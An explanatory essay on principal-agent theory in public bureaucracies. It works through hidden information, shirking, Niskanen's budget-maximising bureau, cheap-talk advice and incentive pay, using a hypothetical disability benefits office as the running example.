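# The principal-agent problem inside public bureaucracies: hidden information, shirking and AI subordinates

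## Superiors, subordinates and what makes a public office different

The principal-agent problem arises when one person hands a task to another who has separate interests and knows more about the work. Economists call the person who delegates the principal and the person who does the work the agent. Inside an office the ordinary words are superior and subordinate, and "subordinate" avoids confusion with software agents. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defined the relationship broadly as one party acting for, or on behalf of, another in some domain of decisions. His examples included employer and employee, and the state and the governed.

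The theory assumes that principal and subordinate have different interests and that the subordinate knows things the principal does not. If either premise fails, most of the problem goes away. A caseworker who wanted exactly what her director wants would do no harm by keeping secrets. Even if their wishes differed, the caseworker would give little trouble if the director could see and judge every move, because, as Ross remarked, the principal could then simply order the act she wants. How often real officials fit these premises is an empirical question.

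### A benefits office

A director runs a hypothetical office that pays disability benefits. Under her, each supervisor leads a team of about a dozen caseworkers. The caseworkers read the medical letters, telephone the claimant, and grant or refuse each claim.

The caseworker knows whether a claim was hard or easy, whether he read the specialist's letter to the end, and whether he refused the claim because the evidence was thin or because a refusal takes less writing. He wants a bearable workload, a secure job and, quite possibly, a fair result for the claimant. His supervisor knows less about any one file but more about which caseworkers are careful and which are merely quick. She wants her team's figures to stand up to scrutiny and would rather not explain problems to the director. The director sees totals, such as claims decided, days per claim and decisions reversed on appeal. She wants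 correct decisions, on time and within budget, and no scandal. The supervisor is therefore a subordinate to the director and a principal to the caseworkers she assigns files to.

### Hidden action, hidden information and what they cost

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished hidden action from hidden information. Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe, usually effort, as when the caseworker skims a medical file and ticks the box that says he has read it. Hidden information is something the subordinate has observed and the principal has not. The director may see that the caseworker issued a refusal and still be unable to tell whether it was the right response to what the file contained. Arrow's own example was a factory in a planned economy, whose managers know its capacity better than the planners do and have reason to understate it because a lower target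 is easier to meet.

Much of the literature uses the insurance terms "moral hazard" and "adverse selection" instead, although Arrow thought they properly fit only special cases. An MIT lecture by Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, gives the standard examples of a driver who becomes reckless after buying insurance (moral hazard) and a smoker who seeks out health insurance because he expects to need it (adverse selection). In an office, the equivalents are a caseworker who slackens once his probation ends and a job applicant who conceals how much he dislikes paperwork.

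Shirking means giving less effort or care than a task requires because the lapse is unlikely to come to light, as with the skimmed medical file. Harris and Raviv (1979) assumed that, other things equal, the agent would rather work less, while the principal cares only about the payoff. They also pointed out that laziness plays no part in Ross's model, where the two parties differ only in their attitudes toward risk. A caseworker who avoids risk by refusing every doubtful claim, because a wrongful grant would stain his record, may be working very hard and still not be doing what the director wants.

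Ross's formal version is short. Let $a$ be the act that the subordinate chooses, $\theta$ the circumstances that neither party controls, and $w(a,\theta)$ the resulting payoff. The principal announces a fee $f(w)$ in advance. The subordinate, whose utility function is $G$, chooses $a$ to maximise

$$E\big[G(f(w(a,\theta)))\big].$$

The principal, whose utility function is $U$, predicts how the subordinate will respond to each possible fee and chooses $f$ to maximise $E[U(w-f)]$, subject to leaving the subordinate enough to take the job. Subtracting a cost of effort from the subordinate's payoff adds shirking to the model.

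Arrow noted that if the outcome depended on the act alone, the principal could infer the act from the result. But chance also affects the outcome, so a decision reversed on appeal might mean that the caseworker was careless or that the claimant submitted a new medical report. The model also depends on $w$, a payoff that the principal can observe and base pay on, and it is not obvious what $w$ would be in a benefits office. The director can count closed claims, but she cannot tell how many were closed correctly without deciding them again.

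Agency cost is what delegation costs once everyone has done what is worth doing about it. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined it as the sum of three items:

1. monitoring expenditures by the principal, which in their usage include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation;
2. bonding expenditures by the agent, meaning whatever the agent spends on assurances that he will not harm the principal;
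3. the residual loss, which is the value the principal still forgoes because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve her best.

Suppose the office spends $100,000 a year on file checks, the caseworkers put $40,000 worth of their own time into writing out reasons that nobody required, and the wrong decisions that slip through cost $200,000. The agency cost is the sum of the three, $340,000. If another $100,000 of checks would prevent only $60,000 of errors, the director does better to accept those errors. Some shirking therefore survives even in a well-run office. In *Papers on the Theory of Agency*, Mitnick treats it as the common logic of the subject that behaviour never quite matches what the principal prefers, because perfecting it costs more than it is worth.

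Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. When a tribunal reverses a refusal, the caseworker has to explain it to his supervisor, who can send him for retraining or put a note on his record. This requires the supervisor to have both knowledge of the conduct and the power to act on it, but often the people who have one lack the other. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives the example of voters, who can punish a government but may know little about what it did. They rely on news media that are well informed but have no formal power to punish. Similarly, a caseworker may know which colleagues skim files but be unable to do anything about it, while the director could act but has never opened the files. *Accountability and Principal-Agent Models* (2012) recommends principal-agent theory as a natural framework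 for such questions, but cautions that it is a flexible family of models rather than a single set of assumptions and results.

These ideas came to the study of government from insurance and corporate finance. The anthology *The Principal Agent Model*, with an introduction by Jean-Jacques Laffont, traces their early development from Arrow on medical care (1963) through Mark Pauly on moral hazard (1968) and Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser on insurance (1971) to Ross. Ross closed by noting that a firm's manager is essentially an agent of its shareholders, and Jensen and Meckling took up that relationship three years later. They stated that the same problem exists in government bureaus and at every level of an organisation, but they analysed only owners and top managers. They warned that relations further down are harder to study because contracts there seldom specify each party's obligations.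 A theory of agency also developed within political science. Mitnick presented an institutional version at the American Political Science Association's 1973 meeting, and says that he and Ross reached the idea independently. Moe's *The New Economics of Organization* (1984) then introduced political scientists to the economists' contractual view of organisations and worked out its implications for public bureaucracy.

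### What sets a public bureau apart from a firm

A theory of bureaucracy built on self-interest already existed by then. The economist Anthony Downs had written a book of about 180,000 words on the subject and squeezed it into a conference paper. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, counts an organisation as a bureau only if it has four features:

1. It is large, in the sense that its highest-ranking members personally know fewer than half of all the members.
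2. Most of its members work there full time and depend on the job for most of their income.
3. It hires, promotes and retains people, at least in theory, on an assessment of how they perform or will perform their roles, and not on religion, race, class or periodic election by outsiders.
4. No outside market evaluates the major part of its output through voluntary exchange.

Each feature has a consequence for control. Size makes relations impersonal. Because members depend on their salary, they take the job seriously, but the bureau also has to compete for them in the labour market. Members have a reason to act in ways that win promotion, since their superiors assess them. Without a market, the bureau cannot use profit to judge particular activities. A bureau does not have to be owned by the government. Downs counted the Roman Catholic Church as a bureau (except for the Pope, whom the cardinals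 elect), along with the University of California and the Chinese Communist army. General Motors was not one, but the public relations department of its Chevrolet division could be. By the same test, a benefits branch of twenty people is only part of a bureau, because its director knows everybody.

The lack of a market probably matters most. A baker who suspects his staff of slacking can check the takings, but the director can't, because claimants do not pay for decisions and no rival office sells better ones. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, adds that agencies usually pursue several goals at once, many of them hard to measure, and that nobody has settled how much each should count. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, must curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even with perfect figures for both, someone would have to decide what "reasonable"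 means, and the answer changes with technology, unemployment and atmospheric conditions.

Comparison helps less in government than in business. General Motors' managers can be compared with Ford's, but a national tax service has counterparts only abroad. Tirole allows that tax collectors with similar tasks can be compared with one another, and so, up to a point, can caseworkers. Performance may therefore be easier to measure for a supervisor judging her team than for a minister judging the director, provided the supervisor knows which files were hard.

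Rules also fix much of what a private employer could vary. Cameron and colleagues describe civil service limits on dismissal and salary changes as a way for politicians to stop themselves from meddling with employees in the grossest ways. Public-sector unions also oppose performance contracts. The director cannot double her best caseworker's pay or quickly dismiss her worst, but the same rules stop a minister from dismissing caseworkers for granting claims in the wrong electoral district.

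Public officials also answer to more than one master. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) contrasts the firm, which has a bottom line, with the public official, who answers to competing political principals, each with some democratic legitimacy. The legislature may want fewer wrongful payments while the minister wants shorter queues and a court wants fuller reasons. These conflicts weaken any scheme of rewards. They also give a caseworker cover, since he can defend a hasty decision by citing the queue and a slow one by citing the court. The essay also objects that the theory assumes principals know what they are doing, when in many organisations subordinates have the expertise, and with it the authority. If the director has never decided a claim and cannot say what a good decision looks like, it is not very clear what would count as departing from what the director wants.

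Tirole insists that government differs from private organizations only in degree, and notes that owners of family firms, partnerships and cooperatives also disagree about goals. Similarly, Arrow observed that superiors in private employment judge executives on criteria that nobody could have written down beforehand. These difficulties are more severe in a benefits office, and its director has fewer means of dealing with them.

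### What officials want

An official's interests can differ from a superior's in more than one direction. Downs assumed only that officials act from self-interest at least part of the time. His list of their goals includes power, income, prestige, security, convenience, loyalty, pride in excellent work and a wish to serve the public interest as they see it. He sorted officials by their dominant goals. Climbers and conservers are purely self-interested, while zealots, advocates and statesmen mix self-interest with loyalty to something larger. The last column of the table applies his types to the benefits office.

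| Type | What the official seeks | What such a caseworker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Climber | More power, income and prestige | Close easy claims fast in the months before a promotion round |
| Conserver | Security and convenience, hence no change | Pass every unusual claim up to the supervisor |
| Zealot | Power, and the success of a narrow policy | Stretch the rules for one group, such as injured veterans |
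| Advocate | Power, and the good of a broader policy area or organisation | Judge proposals inside the office fairly, then side with the office against any outsider |
| Statesman | Influence, and the good of society as a whole | Weigh the claimant's need against the cost to everyone else |

Downs offered the types as hypotheses and did not count how many officials belong to each. A real caseworker may well be a conserver at some times and a zealot about one kind of claim. The scheme is still useful for correcting the simplistic reading of the theory that every subordinate wants to do less. A zealot works late, so a director who looks only for idleness will take him for her best employee. Such people are also motivated by more than money. Arrow conceded that ethics learned in training and concern for reputation govern much professional conduct in ways that the models of his time left out.

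### Control inside the office and control of the office

Political scientists have mostly applied the theory one level higher, with the legislature as principal and the whole agency as its agent. McCubbins and colleagues start from the premise that political control of agencies is a principal-agent problem, because elected officials delegate much policymaking and have limited resources to check the results. *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* describes how the field moved from the work of pioneers such as Downs to theories of this kind of political control.

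Work of that sort often treats the agency as a single actor. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, compare it with research on the individuals inside the agency. They grant that the unified view can explain an agency's cumulative performance well, but say it obscures internal conflicts. They prefer studying individuals because the mechanisms are clear, specific and verifiable. The unified view can miss problems in the benefits office, where a legislature might get a director who fully shares its aims, but claimants could still get careless decisions because she does not decide the claims.

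Relations between director, supervisor and caseworker are thus a separate subject, which the legislature affects mainly by writing the dismissal rules, setting the conflicting goals and funding file checks. Public employees also influence the politicians above them. Moe (2006), in *Political Control and the Power of the Agent*, argued that theorists had neglected this political power, and found that American schoolteachers and their unions were active and influential in choosing the authorities that are supposed to govern them. Caseworkers vote too, and if the minister owes his seat partly to their union, the director may have little backing when she tries to discipline one of its members.

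## Hidden information: what subordinates know and how they use it

Officials can also gain power over their superiors without votes or unions, by knowing more about the work and keeping what they know to themselves. The German sociologist Max Weber argued this in an early twentieth-century essay on bureaucracy, translated in *From Max Weber* (1946). He compared the political master to a dilettante facing an expert, whether that master was a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary monarch or a people with the power of referendum.

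According to Weber, officials everywhere try to widen this advantage through secrecy. He granted that diplomats and generals have good reasons to conceal things, but thought that officials defend the "official secret" far beyond these cases. Prussian officials published only statistics that could not harm their own plans. The Persian shah's treasury officials kept their budgets in a secret script.

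Weber thought an absolute monarch was especially weak against his officials because he had no other source of information, whereas a constitutional king at least heard public criticism. Rulers responded by making experts argue in council, so that each checked the others, or by demanding written memoranda. Frederick William I of Prussia almost never attended his ministers' meetings and ruled through notes in the margins of their papers.

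These examples illustrate the argument but do not test it, and Weber left open whether the power of officials was growing. He pointed out that being indispensable does not make people powerful, since slaves did not rule the societies that depended on their labour. Knowledge gives subordinates power only if it is worth something in their dealings with a superior, and economists have a way to calculate how much it is worth.

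### What a secret about costs is worth

Suppose the director of the benefits office must fund one of its units for a year. Each case costs the unit either 20 or 30, with equal probability, and only the unit's head knows which. The director wants 1,000 cases decided. If she offers 20 per case, a high-cost unit cannot do the work, so she offers 30. A high-cost unit then breaks even, while a low-cost unit spends 20,000 of its 30,000 and keeps 10,000. This surplus is an information rent, which a subordinate keeps because the principal cannot tell an easy task from a hard one. Asking the head would not help, because a head with low costs gains 10,000 by answering "30".

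The director can make that answer less attractive by offering a choice. A head who reports high costs gets 18,000 to decide only 600 cases, while a head who reports low costs gets 26,000 to decide all 1,000. A low-cost head who lied would decide 600 cases for 12,000 and keep 6,000, so the director has to leave him 6,000 for telling the truth, on top of the 20,000 his cases cost. This reduces the rent from 10,000 to 6,000, but 400 cases go undecided whenever costs really are high.

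Let $v$ be what each of those 400 cases is worth to the director. Half the time costs are low and the new offer saves her 4,000. The other half of the time she loses 400 cases, each of which would have brought her $v$ for an outlay of 30. The cut pays only if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4{,}000 \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 400\,(v-30), \quad\text{that is, if } v<40.$$

So a director may sensibly leave undone a case that is worth 35 and would cost 30. More generally, if costs are low with probability $p$, the threshold is

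$$c_{\text{high}}+\frac{p}{1-p}\,(c_{\text{high}}-c_{\text{low}}).$$

If the unit has low costs three times in four, the threshold rises to 60, because the director pays the rent more often and loses the cases less often.

Funding only 600 cases for a head who reports high costs makes sense when the first 600 are urgent claims worth more than 40 each and the rest are routine reviews worth less. If every case were worth the same, the director would do best to fund either all 1,000 or none.

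The director also has to keep her word. Once the head has reported high costs, the director will be tempted to fund the remaining 400 cases at 30 each if they are worth more than that. A low-cost head who expects her to give in will lie about his costs.

A public official usually cannot take the 10,000 home. In *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats*, Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée (2013) describe how officials who must return unspent money at the end of the year can instead spend it on equipment and conference travel, or hide it. They cite a 2005 audit by the US Defense Department's inspector general, which examined 75 selected purchases scheduled for the end of the previous fiscal year and found that 74 were hastily planned or improperly funded. The department had also put $2 billion in an account meant for information technology, apparently to hide it from Congress. These findings suggest why an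 official might want a surplus that she cannot legally pocket, but the selected purchases may not be typical, and the findings do not establish that anyone had overstated costs.

Khalil and colleagues also ask whether a director would try to reduce the rent that the units below her collect. In their model she has a fixed budget and cares about output but also, to some degree, about having money left over for her own projects. If she cares a lot about leftover money, she wants to cut the rent sharply. The funding authority foresees this and gives her a smaller budget, and she then cuts the rent less to protect output. A director devoted to the agency's mission has less interest in savings to begin with. In both cases the model predicts contracts that distinguish only weakly between cheap and expensive units.

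### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

In the example above, the director makes the offer and the unit's head responds. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) instead had the bureau make the offer. He assumed that bureaucrats maximise their total budget, provided it covers their costs, because salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it. He also assumed that a bureau exchanges its whole output for a whole budget, which lets it present the legislature with an all-or-nothing choice.

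1. The legislature values the next unit of output at $a-bQ$, where $Q$ is the quantity already supplied. The most it will pay for the whole package is therefore $B=aQ-\tfrac{b}{2}Q^2$.
2. The lowest cost at which the bureau can produce the package is $TC=cQ+dQ^2$.
3. The budget $B$ is largest at $Q=a/b$, where one more unit would be worth nothing. The bureau goes that far if the budget covers the cost.
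4. If it does not, the bureau stops where the budget only just covers the cost, at $Q=2(a-c)/(b+2d)$.

In Niskanen's numerical case, $a=200$, $b=1$, $c=75$ and $d=0.25$. A competitive industry would produce 100 units. The bureau produces 166.7 and gets a budget of 19,444, which exactly covers its costs. The last unit costs 158 to produce and is worth 33. The legislature accepts this because the total output is worth what it pays, with the gains on the early units covering the losses on the later ones. An auditor looking for waste would find none, because the bureau produces too many units but makes each one as cheaply as possible.

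When $a$ rises to 400, the bureau produces 400 units on a budget of 80,000, although it could produce them for 70,000. Niskanen called the difference "fat" and remarked that such a bureau has no incentive to "either know or reveal" its minimum costs.

The all-or-nothing offer works only if the legislature cannot ask for a smaller package at a fair price. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, explains that the bureau exaggerates the cost of any lower output so that the large package looks like the best available.

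Niskanen had little evidence for any of this. He observed that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their budgets, but this is suggestive at best. He admitted that decisive tests were hard to design, and proposed comparing public bodies with private ones, such as the Social Security Administration with insurance companies.

### Who makes the offer

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen's legislature behaves irrationally, because it tells the bureau the most it would pay for every level of output and lets the bureau pick. Real legislatures make the final budget decision themselves. Niskanen later argued that committees fond of a bureau's work present the full legislature with a yes-or-no vote. Miller and Moe replied that the committee is then making the take-it-or-leave-it offer,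 and that the legislature's own organisation may deserve much of the blame. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, concluded that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can charge its sponsor the full value of each successive unit.

Miller and Moe kept the assumption that bureaucrats maximise their budgets but changed how the bureau and the committee bargain. In their model, the committee pays a flat price per unit. In one version, the committee first reveals how much it would buy at each price, and the bureau exploits this when it reports its costs. In the other, the committee reveals nothing, and the bureau has to declare how much it would supply at each price.

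Concealment gives the bureau a reason to report its costs truthfully. Whatever the price turns out to be, a budget-maximising bureaucrat wants to sell as many units as that price will cover. Declaring fewer would shrink his budget, and he could not deliver more. He therefore does best by declaring his true average cost, $c+dQ$, even though nobody can check it. The committee can then choose the output that is best for society.

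The table applies their formulas to Niskanen's numbers. The legislature's gain is the value of the output minus the budget.

| Arrangement | Output | Budget | Legislature's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau makes an all-or-nothing offer (Niskanen) | 166.7 | 19,444 | 0 |
| Committee reveals its demand and pays per unit (Miller and Moe) | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Committee conceals its demand and pays per unit (Miller and Moe) | 83.3 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

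(The best output here is 83.3, and not the 100 of a competitive industry, because Miller and Moe count all of the bureau's spending as a cost to society, while Niskanen counts part of it as a gain to suppliers.)

In all three rows, only the bureau knows its costs. Almost all of the legislature's loss in the first row comes from the bureau's all-or-nothing offer, so in this case secrecy about costs does comparatively little harm once the bureau can no longer make such an offer.

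Miller and Moe admitted that a perfectly representative committee that hides its demand is unrealistic, but they thought it no more unrealistic than the textbook model of perfect competition. The bureau's honesty in their model also depends on what the bureaucrat wants. If he prefers spare money to a big budget, like the unit's head in the earlier example, he instead declares his higher marginal cost. Output in the concealed-demand case then falls to 62.5, which is too little.

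### Officials who would rather have less to run

Senior officials may not want big budgets. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, complained that Downs and Niskanen both left officials' preferences vague and switched between different meanings of "budget" without noticing.

Shaw's *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* sets out Dunleavy's distinctions between types of agency budget. An agency's core budget covers its own running costs, such as salaries and rent. The bureau budget adds money the agency pays to the private sector, including benefit payments, and the programme budget adds money that other public bodies spend on the agency's behalf. A disability benefits office has an enormous bureau budget, but nearly all of it goes to claimants, so doubling it would do little for the director. Any gains from a larger budget would also reach her colleagues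 whether or not they had pushed for it, so each of them has a reason to leave that work to someone else.

Dunleavy's alternative is "bureau-shaping". He argued that senior officials care most about the status and quality of their work, and prefer giving policy advice in a small, elite office close to ministers. They will therefore hand routine services to other bodies even if this shrinks their budgets.

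Shaw tested this on two New Zealand departments in the late 1990s, and one of them fits well. Senior managers at the Department of Social Welfare, which paid out benefits, had long wanted to give up its services and pressed for a merger that would remove them. The department had 5,980 staff in June 1997, and by late 1999 its successor, a policy ministry, had fewer than 200. The Department of Labour, however, fought to keep its employment service because its leaders feared that their policy staff would receive worse information without it. If Weber was right, that fear was reasonable, because advisers who no longer run a service may become dilettantes themselves.

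British evidence gives the theory less support. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, drew on interviews with 77 serving and retired senior civil servants to examine the "Next Steps" agencies, which Britain had been splitting off from its departments since 1988 to deliver services. They concluded that politicians had played the larger part in creating the agencies, and that senior officials ended up with more management work, which some of them enjoyed. Officials may misremember or flatter their own motives, but these were the people Dunleavy thought best placed to reshape their departments, and many of them did not describe themselves as he had.

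In Shaw's case, the Department of Social Welfare got what it wanted largely by advising ministers. They accepted its view that a new work-for-benefits scheme should cover all claimants of working age. This raised the number affected from 82,672 to 354,234 and strengthened the case for the merger the department wanted. The department may have been right, but it had a stake in the answer, and a minister who knows this has to decide how much of the advice to believe.

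### Advice that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed the case of an adviser whose claims the decision-maker cannot verify. They found that the adviser reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. When the adviser's interests are further from the decision-maker's, the ranges must be fewer and wider for the decision-maker to believe the report.

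In a simple version of the problem, a supervisor knows how many hours of overtime his team needs, which could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The director wants to grant exactly the hours needed, while the supervisor always wants 10 more. Each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the hours granted and the hours they want.

An exact figure cannot be believed. If the director took reports at face value, a supervisor who needed 40 hours would report 50. If she subtracted 10 from every report, he would report 60. But a cruder report, "low" or "high", can survive. Suppose "low" covers needs from 0 up to some point $m$, and "high" covers the rest. The director grants the midpoint of whichever range she hears. For the supervisor to be honest on both sides of $m$, he has to be indifferent at $m$ itself, which means that the figure he wants, $m+10$,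 lies halfway between the two grants:

$$m+10=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{2}+\frac{m+100}{2}\right), \quad\text{so } m=30.$$

A supervisor who reports "low" gets 15 hours, and one who reports "high" gets 65. A supervisor who needs 29 hours would like 39. Reporting "low" leaves him 24 hours short of that and reporting "high" would put him 26 over, so he truthfully reports "low". The gap between the two grants deters small exaggerations.

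Lecture slides from Columbia University derive the general rule for payoffs of this kind. In the overtime example, each range is longer than the one below it by four times the gap in interests. The next table shows the most informative reports the director can believe.

| Extra hours the supervisor always wants | Ranges he can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 5 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 |
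| 10 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 or more | None |

The ranges are widest at the top because the supervisor is always tempted to ask for more, which makes a claim of great need the least informative one he can make. He gains nothing from this on average, because the director's grants still average 50 hours, the same as the average need. Both would be better off if she could believe him. When the gap is small, she may do better to let him set the overtime, which is one argument for giving subordinates discretion.

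If the supervisor and the director wanted exactly the same thing, he could report the precise figure and she could believe it, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains. His reports would be useless to her if their interests were exactly opposed. Crawford and Sobel analyzed the cases in between. Their theorem is still correct, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a sound one in their *Corrigendum*.

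The theorem describes the best outcome the director can hope for. There is always another equilibrium in which she ignores every report and the supervisor, knowing this, says nothing useful. The example also assumes that she knows how far his wishes differ from hers, that he knows the true need, and that he faces no penalty for a false report. In an office with several levels, each person who passes the report upward may make it less precise.

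### Lying, selective reporting and failing to find out

A subordinate can mislead a director by making a false statement, by making a true but partial one, or by deliberately remaining uninformed. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on communication into models where people can lie freely, such as Crawford and Sobel's, and models where they can withhold facts but not falsify them. The head who reports a cost of 30 when it is 20 is lying, while Weber's Prussian statisticians reported selectively by publishing only harmless figures.

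If a supervisor can lie freely, the director can only discount what he tells her. She can do better if he cannot forge his monthly backlog figures but can choose which months to show. Knowing that all twelve figures exist, she can assume that the missing ones are bad, which gives him a reason to show a merely mediocre month. This reasoning fails if he might never have compiled the figures, because his silence could then mean that he doesn't know them.

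That gives some subordinates a reason to stay ignorant. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) starts from Crawford and Sobel's problem, but its adviser must first spend time or money to get his information, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. In the overtime example, a supervisor who can credibly say only "low" or "high" has no reason to spend a day finding out whether his team needs 50 hours or 60. Weber made a related comparison between officials and businessmen. A firm that miscalculates loses money and may fail, while an error in official statistics has no direct economic consequences for the official who made it.

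Principals can also fail to uncover what their subordinates know. Gailmard (2002), in *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, modelled a bureau that hides its costs from several legislative principals, each of whom can investigate. Each has a reason to leave the work to the others, so together they may investigate too little. For some parameter values in the model, a more effective auditing technology leaves the principals worse off as a group.

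Ignorance is the hardest of the three to punish. The director can disprove a lie if she finds the true figure and expose a selective report if she finds the omitted pages. But a supervisor who never samples his team's refusals can truthfully say that he knows of no problem with them.

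## Hidden action: shirking and how it differs from sabotage and dissent

A supervisor who never samples his team's refusals doesn't know how carefully they made them. One inequality is enough to work out what it would cost to make a caseworker read every medical letter.

### The price of care

Suppose a caseworker who reads a file carefully decides it correctly with probability 0.9, and one who skims it does so with probability 0.6. Careful reading costs him 15, meaning that he would want at least 15 for the extra time and tedium. The director cannot watch him read, but a panel later establishes whether each decision was right, so she can add a bonus $b$ to his salary for every correct file. He will take care if

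$$0.9b-15\;\ge\;0.6b,\quad\text{that is, if } b\ge 50.$$

With a bonus of 50, the director expects to pay a careful caseworker 45 per file. Subtracting 15 for the effort of taking care leaves him with 30. She cannot get careful work for less, because a careful caseworker has to end up at least as well off as a careless one, who is right six times in ten and would also collect 30 on average.

He keeps this surplus only because his pay for a file cannot fall below zero. If the director could pay him 20 for a correct file and fine him 30 for a wrong one, the gap would still be 50, so he would still take care, but her expected payment would drop to 15. Few public offices can fine their staff like this, and a caseworker who dislikes risk would want extra pay for accepting it.

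The surplus also prevents some worthwhile care. If a correct decision is worth $v$ to the director, care adds $0.3v$, which exceeds its real cost of 15 whenever $v$ is above 50. But she has to pay 45 for it, so she will do so only if $v$ is above 150. When a correct decision is worth 100, care would add 30 at a real cost of 15, but she is still better off accepting skimming.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, lists three cases in which the problem disappears:

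1. Luck plays no part. The director pays a flat fee for a correct file and nothing for a wrong one.
2. The subordinate does not mind risk and can bear losses, as with the fine of 30.
3. Careless work sometimes produces a result that careful work never does, such as a refusal that quotes another claimant's medical report. The director can then pay a flat wage and punish that one mistake severely.

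Most civil services pay a fixed salary, so $b$ is zero. The caseworker saves 15 on every file he skims and loses nothing, but he gets 400 of 1,000 files wrong instead of 100. Holmström treats this case briefly because a fixed payment is the cheapest way to buy low effort.

That conclusion assumes the caseworker has no other reason to want the file right. Suppose a correct decision is worth $m$ to him, because he cares about the claimant, wants a promotion or would be ashamed in front of his colleagues. He then takes care if $0.3(b+m)\ge 15$, so an $m$ of 50 is enough even without a bonus. How much he dislikes taking care matters just as much. Holmstrom (1979) remarked in a footnote to *Moral hazard and observability* that the loss from hidden effort is generally smaller when the unpleasantness of each extra unit of effort rises more steeply. At the extreme, there is no loss if someone does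 not mind working up to the level the principal wants and would never go beyond it.

### Which signals of effort are worth using

The director may have other evidence of care besides the panel's verdict. Holmstrom worked out when such evidence can improve a contract, and Steven Shavell reached the same answer independently. According to their informativeness principle, an extra signal has value if and only if it carries information about what the subordinate did beyond what the outcome already conveys. Let $x$ be the outcome, $y$ the extra signal and $a$ the subordinate's action. The signal is worthless if their joint probability splits into

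$$f(x,y;a)=g(x,y)\,h(x;a),$$

because once the director knows $x$, the chance of seeing any particular $y$ no longer depends on $a$.

Suppose careful caseworkers telephone the claimant's doctor on 80% of files and careless ones on 20%, and the telephone system logs the calls. A careful caseworker produces a correct file with a logged call 72% of the time ($0.9\times0.8$), and a careless one only 12% of the time. If the director pays the bonus only when she sees both, it has to satisfy $0.6b\ge15$, so 25 is enough. Her expected payment falls from 45 to 18, and the caseworker's surplus falls from 30 to 3. The saving lasts until caseworkers learn to dial and hang up, because the log then no longer distinguishes careful caseworkers from careless ones.

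The next table applies Holmström's reasoning to other facts the director might learn about a wrong decision.

| Fact | Should it affect pay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| His colleagues also made many errors that month | Yes | The files were probably hard, so his error is weaker evidence of carelessness |
| A hospital never sent the records he had asked for | Yes | A careful caseworker might have made the same mistake |
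| The claimant lost a large benefit, not a small one | No | Care affects whether he makes an error, not how much the claim was worth |
| The file has an odd number | No | It would add luck to his pay and nothing else |

The row about the size of the benefit follows Holmström's account of insurance deductibles. A householder's precautions may affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, so the householder should pay a fixed amount after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest. The row about colleagues seems to violate a familiar accounting rule that people should answer only for what they control. Holmström replies that the caseworker's own results already depend on things he does not control, and that his colleagues' results help filter those things out.

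Under these schemes, a director must sometimes withhold a bonus from a caseworker she knows was careful. If she offers a bonus of 50, she knows he will take care, so when a file still comes out wrong, the cause is bad luck. But if she paid him anyway, he would have no reason to be careful with the next file.

Holmstrom proved that even casual supervision is worth using if it costs nothing, but his proof doesn't show how much it is worth. In *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) point out that the benefits of a more precise signal are hard to quantify and to weigh against its cost. The original proof also used a mathematical shortcut that checks only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that also covers large changes.

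A floor on pay creates another exception. Suppose careless caseworkers sometimes make absurd errors that careful ones never make. An absurd error proves carelessness, but if any error already costs a caseworker his whole bonus and the director cannot cut his pay further, she cannot use that proof in setting his pay. In an office with fixed salaries, nearly all evidence about effort is useless to her unless it affects promotion, assignments or dismissal.

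### Sabotage, dissent, overload and incapacity

Repeated wrong decisions don't establish that anyone was shirking. Langbein (2008), in *Controlling Federal Agencies*, follows Brehm and Gates in separating shirking (doing nothing) from sabotage (doing something the principals do not want). She also counts expert work unrelated to the agency's goals as shirking. It seems clearer to use "shirking" for withholding effort and "sabotage" for deliberately working to defeat the principal's aim.

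Suppose a caseworker thinks a new rule for refusing claims is cruel, and writes each refusal with a legal flaw so that a tribunal will overturn it. Each refusal that stands causes him distress worth 40. Planting the flaw takes effort worth 15 and cuts the chance that the refusal stands from 0.6 to 0.1. On a fixed salary he plants it, because it reduces his expected distress by 20. A bonus of a little over 10 for each refusal that stands would stop the sabotage, but he would still only skim the cases. Getting him to work carefully would take a bonus of 90, compared with 50 for someone indifferent to the rule. If his distress were below 30, sabotage would not be worth the effort, so an official who cares only about his own comfort never sabotages anything.

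A principled dissenter objects openly. He may write a memorandum against the rule, ask to be assigned other files or resign, and he may go on applying the rule in the meantime. Even if he refuses outright, the director has no problem of hidden action, because she knows what he did and can decide how to respond.

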